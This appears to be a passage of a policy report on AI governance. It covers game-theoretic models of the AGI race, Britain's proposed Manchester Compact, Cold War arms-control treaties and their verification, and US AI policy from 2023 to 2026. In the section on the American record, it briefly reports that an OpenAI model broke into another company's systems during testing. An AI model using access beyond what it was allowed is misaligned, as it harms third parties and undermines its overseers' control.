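| One state's rules spread | Companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere | Strong in the leading state | Low |
| Fragmentation | States value sovereignty or security more than efficiency | Strong | Low |

Stricter national rules make differences between countries' rules more expensive. Companies may then support common rules, so that tighter domestic control would go with more international coordination. But governments that regard AI as part of national security may accept the expense and insist on their own systems, which reduces coordination as control tightens. Rivalry presumably makes this more likely, because it leads states to value independence more.

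Common standards can also arise without an agreement between states. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them worldwide. A planner who saw similar AI products everywhere might wrongly conclude that governments had coordinated. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that EU rules will have this effect on AI, partly because Meta and Apple delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe.

They also warn that companies could bring about harmonisation themselves by persuading many governments to adopt equally lax rules. International coordination would then be high, but domestic regulation would be weak.

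They forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which states regulate independently on the issues that matter most to them and cooperate selectively, mainly with allies. Similarly, Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the academic article behind the model, describes pressure to harmonise rules within clubs of countries with similar interests, held back by a tendency towards isolation. The model gives the order of moves and the considerations behind them but no numerical payoffs, so nobody can use it to calculate how burdensome the differences between states' rules must become before they harmonise them.

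### Two RAND models of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) specifies payoffs for a race between two identical countries. Each chooses once, at the same time as the other, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. Each has a 50% chance of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

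If two countries are both cautious and one accelerates, its expected prize grows by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it loses c. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed cautious. When c is larger, it is a coordination game, where each country prefers to do whatever the other does.

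To take some invented numbers, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is then 20.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the fast country, 30 for the cautious one | 50 for the fast country, 10 for the cautious one |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

One way to measure rivalry is the difference between A and B, which is how much a country loses by coming second. In this example, cooperation becomes stable when the shared danger rises from 10 to 30, even though rivalry stays the same. Two equally hostile pairs of states could therefore behave quite differently.

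*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, draws a similar distinction between building nuclear weapons and using them. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds alone can take from its rival. Using them is closer to a coordination game, since each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. Anyone who compares AI to nuclear weapons has to say whether AI resembles the decision to build them or the decision to use them.

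The results also depend on an assumption about who causes the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious country wins. A country whose rival is racing therefore cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, so it races too, however large c is. If both countries instead lost c only when an accelerating country won, the result would change. With the same numbers, a country would prefer caution even against a racing rival once c exceeded 80, so strict domestic rules would make sense without any agreement.

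In a second version, AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn smaller returns from AI until it does. They can agree to stay cautious and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement. Suppose c is again 10, and in each round before AGI a country earns 5 if both are cautious, 4 if both race, and 8 if it races alone. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, keeping the agreement is worth 105 and breaking it about 92. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it 66. As AGI gets closer, the threat of punishment matters less, and cooperation depends more on whether the danger outweighs the prize.

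The threat also works only if each side can detect that the other is racing. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation needs ways to verify what each country is doing, as well as a shared view of the risks. They note that the model leaves out differences between the countries, private information and the possibility that a latecomer benefits from the leader's work. For example, if a country could cheaply copy its rival's AGI, A − B would shrink, and so would the incentive to race.

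*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes accumulating risks such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intend. The two powers might then work together to stop the technology from spreading.

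Repeated play can support cooperation in one RAND model but worsens competition in the other, Root's. This may be because Root introduces wonder weapons before repeating the game. A country that fears one decisive breakthrough cannot count on a later round to punish cheating. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also argues that states cannot credibly threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. If so, the sabotage option in Root's opening game may not be realistic for either power.

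In all the models, a large enough shared danger can make rivals cooperate. The models cover domestic control in less detail. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments fully control how fast their companies go. Mutual caution in their model is both strict policy at home and cooperation abroad, so neither can occur without the other.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would have four "guardrails":

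- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. Burnham also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill, but the bill covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, not the safety of AI models.

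Putnam's model suggests a case for this order. A government that has not fixed its own rules can accept a wider range of deals, which suits a country that wants to be a broker. Ministers who want stricter rules could also use an international commitment to win the argument at home, as the German government's expansionists did in 1978. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Waiting for common rules would also give developers less reason to move to a more lenient country.

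But Britain gives up some bargaining power. Its negotiators can't say that British law rules out a weak compact, and they may find it hard to show that Britain could carry out a strong one. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by the government's AI Security Institute, but they can refuse. If Britain signed up to independent checks and Parliament then rejected the necessary law, that would be involuntary defection.

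The greatest obstacle to agreement is probably outside Britain. In September, Burnham offered the United Nations General Assembly Britain's services as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hours earlier, President Donald Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", as Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If the strictest rules Washington would accept are weaker than the minimum the stricter states would accept, changing British law will not produce terms that both could sign.

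Britain could make agreement easier by asking for less, and the four guardrails are general enough to fit many national policies. They may be too general, because a compact that every government can sign without changing its rules would increase formal coordination but leave domestic control unchanged. Britain has also been selective about which agreements it joins. In September it had not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026).

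A broker can also try to change how governments see the danger. The AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026), and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If the United States and China came to share that assessment, c would rise for both. But the institute also said in the letter, which Byrne (2026) quotes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up development. In the repeated game, the threat of future punishment weakens as AGI gets closer, so the institute's findings give governments reasons to race as well as to cooperate.

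Britain's decision to wait for the compact before legislating may itself create a correlation between international coordination and domestic control. Both would rise if the compact succeeds and a law follows, and both would stay low if the talks fail and the law never comes. This correlation would result from one government's choice to negotiate first and legislate later, which a later prime minister could reverse.

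### Strong links without a fixed direction

These models give planners good reason to think that the three variables affect each other, but not that they rise and fall together. A stricter domestic law can widen the range of possible international agreements or leave none, and rivals may race or cooperate depending on how much danger they see.

Domestic control and international coordination can be strongly linked yet appear unrelated across all futures if the link is positive in some and negative in others. Suppose their correlation is 0.8 in half of all plausible futures and −0.8 in the other half. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for mixed futures, they fall on opposite sides of their medians in about 20% of the futures with a positive link and 80% of those with a negative link. The overall share is 50%, the same as if they were unrelated. A merged axis would then fail even though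 each variable strongly influences the other.

The direction of the link can also change suddenly. In the RAND example, mutual caution is unstable when c is 19 and stable when it is 21. An accident or a convincing safety report could move two governments across that threshold without making them any friendlier. A correlation measured before the change would be a poor guide to the relationship afterward.

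The only link that seems fairly stable is between a state's ability to enforce domestic rules and its ability to keep an international agreement about them. But a government that can restrain its developers can also order them to race, so strong control does not necessarily produce coordination.

Formal models cannot show how often each case will occur. Nobody has measured A, B, c or the chance of AGI in a given year, so governments act on their own guesses. Those guesses can be poor. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries, although they were allies who met often. The models are more useful for checking a scenario than for estimating its probability. A writer whose scenario has hostile powers signing an AI treaty should be able to say what danger they both see, how each would detect cheating, and who at home could block the deal.

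## Arms control between hostile powers: the historical record

A scenario in which hostile powers sign an AI treaty has Cold War precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties limiting weapons they both feared during more than four decades of rivalry. Six episodes show how much coordination can vary while hostility lasts. Domestic control here means a state's power over the laboratories, factories and companies that made the weapons.

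### Six episodes from 1946 to 1987

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, inspect every country and punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and the plan never took effect.

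Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act before the outcome was known, and President Harry Truman signed it that August. The act gave a civilian commission a monopoly over the material for bombs and the plants that made it. It also stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. American domestic control became extremely strong, while coordination with the Soviet Union failed and even coordination with Britain, an ally, shrank.

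The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The crisis shook the leaders on both sides and first pushed them to pursue real nuclear arms control, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a history from the American Foreign Service Association. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the three countries could detect each other's explosions from a distance. It left out underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes, because the Americans wanted more inspections than the Soviets would accept. All three countries stopped the banned tests, though they kept testing underground for decades and some of those explosions leaked radioactive material.

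The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which dealt mainly with other countries' weapons. They presented identical drafts in August 1967, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and opened their civilian nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept inspections. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the signing, which delayed American ratification but did not prevent it. Most members have kept their promises, although Iraq ran a secret weapons programme and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb.

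Both superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their dominance, because both feared such challenges could make war between them more likely. This kind of coordination can survive a lot of hostility because it mostly restricts other countries. It didn't require either superpower to limit its own arsenal, apart from a vague promise to negotiate disarmament.

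In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit their countries' arsenals. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to two small missile-defence sites. Relations were thawing, though American forces had begun mining North Vietnam's harbours less than three weeks before the signing. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

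Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes how Nixon used the ABM negotiations to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time. States can therefore use a treaty to compete as well as to restrain competition.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969. The Soviet government signed the convention and then used its firm control over its scientists to violate it, building a vast secret programme partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

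Talks on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in November 1983, the same year President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Four years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The American plant, in Utah, belonged to a private company. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

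| Episode | Rivalry | Coordination | Domestic control | Means of checking | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan and Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Medium, rising | None | Strong | Inspections proposed | No agreement |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | High, easing | Medium | Strong | Detection from a distance | Largely |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | High | High, mostly binding others | Strong | IAEA inspections of non-nuclear states | Largely |
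| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Medium | Medium | Strong | Satellites | Largely, for as long as they lasted |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Medium | High on paper | Strong | None | The Soviet Union cheated massively |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High, falling | High, for one class of missile | Strong | Satellites and resident inspectors | For about three decades |

These scores are rough judgements made with hindsight, and they cover only the two superpowers. Even so, rivalry did not rule out coordination, and a planner who treated them as a single axis would have failed to anticipate most of these treaties.

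Domestic control was strong in every case in the table, including when the Baruch Plan failed, when the Soviet Union cheated and when both sides destroyed their missiles. Strong control is therefore not enough to produce coordination. Because the level of control did not vary, the table cannot show whether it correlates with coordination. It also cannot show what happens when governments have a weak hold on the people who build a dangerous technology, which may be the more relevant case for AI.

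### Crises and thaws

The superpowers signed none of the five sets of agreements at the peak of a crisis. The test ban followed a near-disaster and several months of better relations. SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention came during a thaw. The INF talks failed in 1983, when tension was arguably at its height, and the superpowers signed the treaty in 1987, when Gorbachev had been in power for more than two years. The political scientist Jane Vaynman nevertheless titles her chapter on the treaty "Agreement at the Height of Tension" in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest case of agreement without much of a thaw, and it required the least of the superpowers themselves.

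Hostility can also undo an agreement made in a calmer period. New START, a 2010 US–Russian treaty, limited deployed nuclear warheads to 1,550 (RAND, *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe*, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and tied its return to an end of American military support for Ukraine (*The Potential Extension of New START*, from the Hungarian foreign-policy institute HIIA). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. This left both arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades, and there were no active negotiations to replace them (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

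Hostile governments can agree on some forms of coordination more easily than others. Sokov, in *End of New START*, argues that governments can negotiate measures against unintended conflict even when relations are bad, and that these could prepare the way for broader treaties. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a statement commits a government to much less than a limit on its weapons does. A coordination axis that runs only from "no agreement" to "agreement" would not distinguish between them.

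### The cost of letting inspectors in

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreement. Fear of cheating can prevent such an agreement, though a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

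In their model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly build a new weapon. A deal is "closed" if A relies on its own spies and satellites, and "open" if B cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors. B will keep a closed deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that A detects an attempt, and k is the attempt's cost. S is the total value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than after getting caught, and δ discounts the next period. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

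An open deal must pass a similar test. The information A gathers must also not improve its prospects in a conflict so much that A would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal.

The two requirements can rule out an agreement, as in this invented example. Suppose δ is 0.95, so lasting peace is worth 20 to the two states together. Without a deal they would fight or race, leaving A with 12 and B with 6. The weapon would raise B's payoff from 6 to 18, and each attempt to build it would lower B's payoff by 0.1.

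| Chance of a secret success per period | Detection rate that A needs, if monitoring reveals no other secrets | Most that conflict can be worth to A after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 12.9 |
| 15% | 82% | 12.3 |

When B can build the weapon faster, A needs to see more, but B can safely reveal less. If A's satellites detect only 30% of attempts, a deal requires inspections in both rows, and those in the second row must be more thorough and more discreet.

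Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods, including Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took his obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore could not prove that it had suspended the programmes without putting Saddam at risk.

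Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and telling which they were making required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared Britain was to honour its promise of protection against Germany.

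For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman compare failed and successful talks on similar weapons. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when verifying it would have required inspections in both countries. SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved, and it limited launchers because satellites could detect them more reliably than the missiles. But the military balance also changed between the two talks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification. The Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent, and by 1972 it had largely caught up.

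The INF talks provide better evidence because the weapons stayed the same. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that the same terms would give Soviet inspectors access to American stealth and radar secrets. Both sides eventually accepted narrower inspections. A Soviet factory made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one, so American engineers devised an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's technical details.

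But politics changed as well as technology. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so the same inspections seemed less dangerous. The severity of the trade-off depends partly on a leader's judgement, which a new leader can revise. It may therefore also depend on rivalry, since a government that expects an attack has more to fear from inspectors.

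The arms races in these three periods account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes them important cases, but it does not show that the trade-off prevented agreement in all of them.

### Other reasons that rivals agree or refuse

Sceptics of arms control doubt that better inspections would help. NIPP (2026), from an American defence think tank, draws on the strategist Colin Gray to argue that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that the United States tends to tolerate violations to protect the arms control process. The Soviet biological programme fits this view well. The INF Treaty fits it less well, unless Soviet leaders had stopped regarding the missiles it banned as critical by 1987. But if sceptics decide that a capability was not critical only after a state has given it up, no treaty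 could refute their argument.

Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that many discussions turn to enforcement before explaining why adversaries would negotiate at all. Domestic politics is a common explanation for why agreements fail, since hawks can block a treaty and so shrink the win-set, the range of deals that could pass at home. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object mostly because the other side refuses thorough inspections, which brings the argument back to the trade-off between transparency and security.

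Vaynman's book gives domestic politics a larger role. She argues that upheaval in a rival country, such as a new leader or mass protests, makes agreement more likely because it creates doubt about what the rival wants. If a government is 90% sure that its opponent would cheat, it won't negotiate. If upheaval lowers its estimate to 50%, a deal with intensive monitoring may be worth the risk. Between friendlier states, a government that saw only a 10% chance of cheating could rely on an informal understanding, but at 50% it will want a written agreement with light monitoring.

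If she is right, formal coordination is most likely at moderate levels of trust. It would become more likely as bitter rivals grow less certain of each other's hostility, and as friends grow less certain of each other's goodwill. A single correlation between rivalry and coordination might not show this pattern either.

### What the treaties leave uncertain

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Voluntary limits between serious rivals must be rarer, because her count includes agreements between countries with fairly good relations and limits that victors imposed on losers, as in the Treaty of Versailles. Five of the six episodes discussed here ended in a signed agreement, which makes agreement look far easier than it was. Coe and Vaynman's work is valuable partly because it includes failures.

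The six episodes are also not independent tests, because they involve the same two superpowers and later negotiators learned from earlier treaties. A contest among several AI powers might go differently.

Some of the treaties may only have recorded what governments would have done anyway. Nixon gave up biological weapons before the convention existed, and many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would never have tried to build a bomb. The test ban left both superpowers free to improve their weapons underground. By contrast, Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. No one can know how the Cold War would have gone without the treaties, but the INF Treaty is the hardest to dismiss, because both countries destroyed modern missiles they had recently paid for.

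### Carrying the lessons over to AI

Many of the conditions that made nuclear agreements possible are missing for AI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues consider this problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Most contributors think traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI.

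A chapter by Vaynman and Volpe, which builds on their 2023 paper *Dual Use Deception*, places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology runs through much of the economy and the armed forces. AI presents a severe version of the transparency–security trade-off. An IAEA inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector who examined an AI model closely enough to rule out military use might learn the country's algorithms, training data and deployment plans.

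Data centres are a partial exception, since large ones are about as hard to hide as battleships. But a satellite photograph can't show what their chips are computing. The INF sensor suggests that negotiators would need a device that confirms one fact about a computation and reveals nothing else. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both superpowers could still enlarge their arsenals by putting several warheads on one missile. A treaty that capped computing power would similarly leave developers free to get more from each chip.

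Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it, although running it at scale takes hardware. This weakens the comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce. The United States and China may still share the interest that the United States and the Soviet Union had in keeping dangerous capabilities from others. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. He worries more that it will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which would threaten both governments.

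A shared fear may not be enough for rivals to agree on arms control. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) sees the safety of the most advanced systems as the closest equivalent to the dangers that united the superpowers. But he warns that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, also have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up.

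The largest difference may be in domestic control. In 1946 the US government owned the plants that made bomb material. Today private companies lead AI development, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, writes that Washington has only limited influence over them. It would need more influence before it could promise Beijing what those companies would do. The INF inspections in Utah show that private ownership need not prevent such a promise, but a missile maker that depends on government contracts is easier to direct than a company with customers worldwide.

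Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones instead of trying to limit AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the rules. Companies might join for access to government markets, much as nuclear exporters coordinated their rules in the 1970s partly to keep competition fair.

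Under this proposal, a state could cheat by leaving the watermark off and calling the system civilian, so the cartel would still need the kind of inspections that rivals resist. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel could work only if secret leads were short and gave no decisive advantage. They expect that no country would sign if the first to build AGI could disarm its rivals, because the temptation to cheat would be too strong.

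## Does security rivalry weaken domestic AI rules?

Washington would need more influence over its AI companies before it could promise Beijing anything about them, so it matters whether rivalry weakens that influence. Many politicians and companies argue that a country that burdens its own developers will lose to one that does not. If governments regularly accept this argument, high rivalry will tend to come with weak domestic control, and scenario writers will have a good reason to combine the two into one axis.

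### From fear of a rival to a weaker rule

The causal claim has four steps, and each needs different evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Officials fear that a rival will pull ahead | Private assessments, since public statements may be for effect |
| Politicians and companies use that fear to argue against rules | Speeches, hearings and lobbying documents |
| The argument changes a decision | A draft that officials weakened for this reason, or rules that loosen as rivalry grows |
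| Developers have fewer obligations | Legal texts from before and after |

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) collects dozens of examples that support the second step. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style rules. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and that state AI laws could undermine national security.

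Such statements are weak evidence for the third step, because a senator who already dislikes regulation will cite China whether or not China affected his view. Appeals to rivalry with China can also fail. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters called the ban necessary to win the AI race, but it never became law.

People also use the race to argue for more oversight. Abiri notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both invoked national security when they proposed that federal agencies work with companies to assess powerful AI systems. Democrats in Congress have argued that well-designed rules would help America lead.

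### The American record from 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October, directed agencies to protect Americans from the risks of AI. It also called for measures to strengthen American leadership in the technology, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Its firmest demand was that companies training the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Biden based this demand on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilising industry. About two weeks earlier, his administration had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The government therefore imposed this safety rule when rivalry was already intense, and used a national security law to do it.

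President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report safety tests. He signed a replacement three days later. He called the old requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The government's web page for it, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance". The plan still covers safety, giving priority to testing models and preventing biological attacks. But it applies mainly to the government rather than to companies, as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes, so it put few new duties on developers.

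In February 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to shift the AI conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In practice, the administration then began to move back toward safety. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a government centre test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

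On 2 June Trump signed a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The journalist Claire Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, nevertheless saw it as a sharp change.

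In July the administration began dictating which companies and agencies could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. If the report is right, a voluntary framework became a form of state direction in about six weeks.

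That same month OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Trump said he was considering controls but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). Two months later he and six companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". The one-page text calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is mostly company self-governance, meaning developers set their own safety rules.

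| Date | What officials said | What changed for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI must be safe, and America must lead | They had to report safety tests of the largest models |
| January 2025 | The old rules threatened American leadership | The reporting duty ended |
| July 2025 | America is in a race for global dominance | Little |
| June 2026 | Heavy regulation would stifle innovation | They could volunteer their models for government testing |
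| July 2026 | The White House does not approve releases | The government reportedly chose who got access |
| September 2026 | The industry can police itself | Six companies promised audits and internal controls |

The right-hand column shows a drop in domestic control in 2025, then a partial return of state involvement, although the president kept using the same language. A score based on speeches alone would show the drop but not the recovery. On the day of the accord, the president also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but this changed only what officials said.

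The events of July to September come closest to showing the third step. An alarming incident created pressure for rules, the president cited China as a reason for caution, and the resulting measures were voluntary. But nobody knows whether he would have chosen binding rules if China had been far behind.

### Party, money and doubts about the rules

The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order. Its stated objections were that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and the passage did not mention China. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House collection of praise for the plan, quotes one supporter who welcomed the plan's commitment to free speech and its break with Biden's "efforts to centrally control AI development". People with these views would probably have wanted the repeal even without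 a foreign rival.

Money is another possible explanation. In 2025 some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Donations alone do not prove that the donors changed policy, but the review period in the June order is stronger evidence of industry influence. Wang (王, 2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("The US issues a new AI executive order"), reports that an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, that some in the industry pressed for 14, and that the White House settled on 30. He also mentions that the administration wanted to keep up the pace of AI development for great-power competition. Wang writes for the Chinese military press and had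 no inside view of these negotiations, but if he is right, lobbying and rivalry both helped weaken the rule.

Economic motives are hard to separate from rivalry, because an official who wants more data centres can justify them as an investment or as a way to compete with rival countries. The June order includes both justifications, crediting lighter rules with "tremendous technological growth and economic investment" and also promising global dominance.

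Officials may also weaken a rule because they doubt it would work. When China finalised its 2023 rules for AI services, it dropped blanket licensing, which fits the race argument. But it also dropped an accuracy requirement that Abiri calls unrealistic, and a government with no foreign rival might have dropped that too.

Rivalry with China changed too little to explain two shifts in American AI policy. The rules changed with the party in power when Trump replaced Biden, but both presidents faced the same rival, and Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. In 2026 the government became more involved as models became better at hacking, even though the president and the rival stayed the same.

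Security rivalry may still explain why the US has no federal licensing law. Abiri finds that both parties are reluctant to accept strict limits unless China accepts comparable ones. Constant rivalry could keep rules from ever becoming very strict, while party politics and accidents tighten or loosen them within that limit.

### The case against deregulating to win

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three assumptions, all of them wrong:

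- *A lead will last.* The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- *Rules slow innovation down.* Clear rules reduce uncertainty, and environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
- *Speed makes a country safer.* Deregulation spreads tools for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and could end with AI that nobody controls.

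If every country reasons this way, all of them become less safe, hence the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title.

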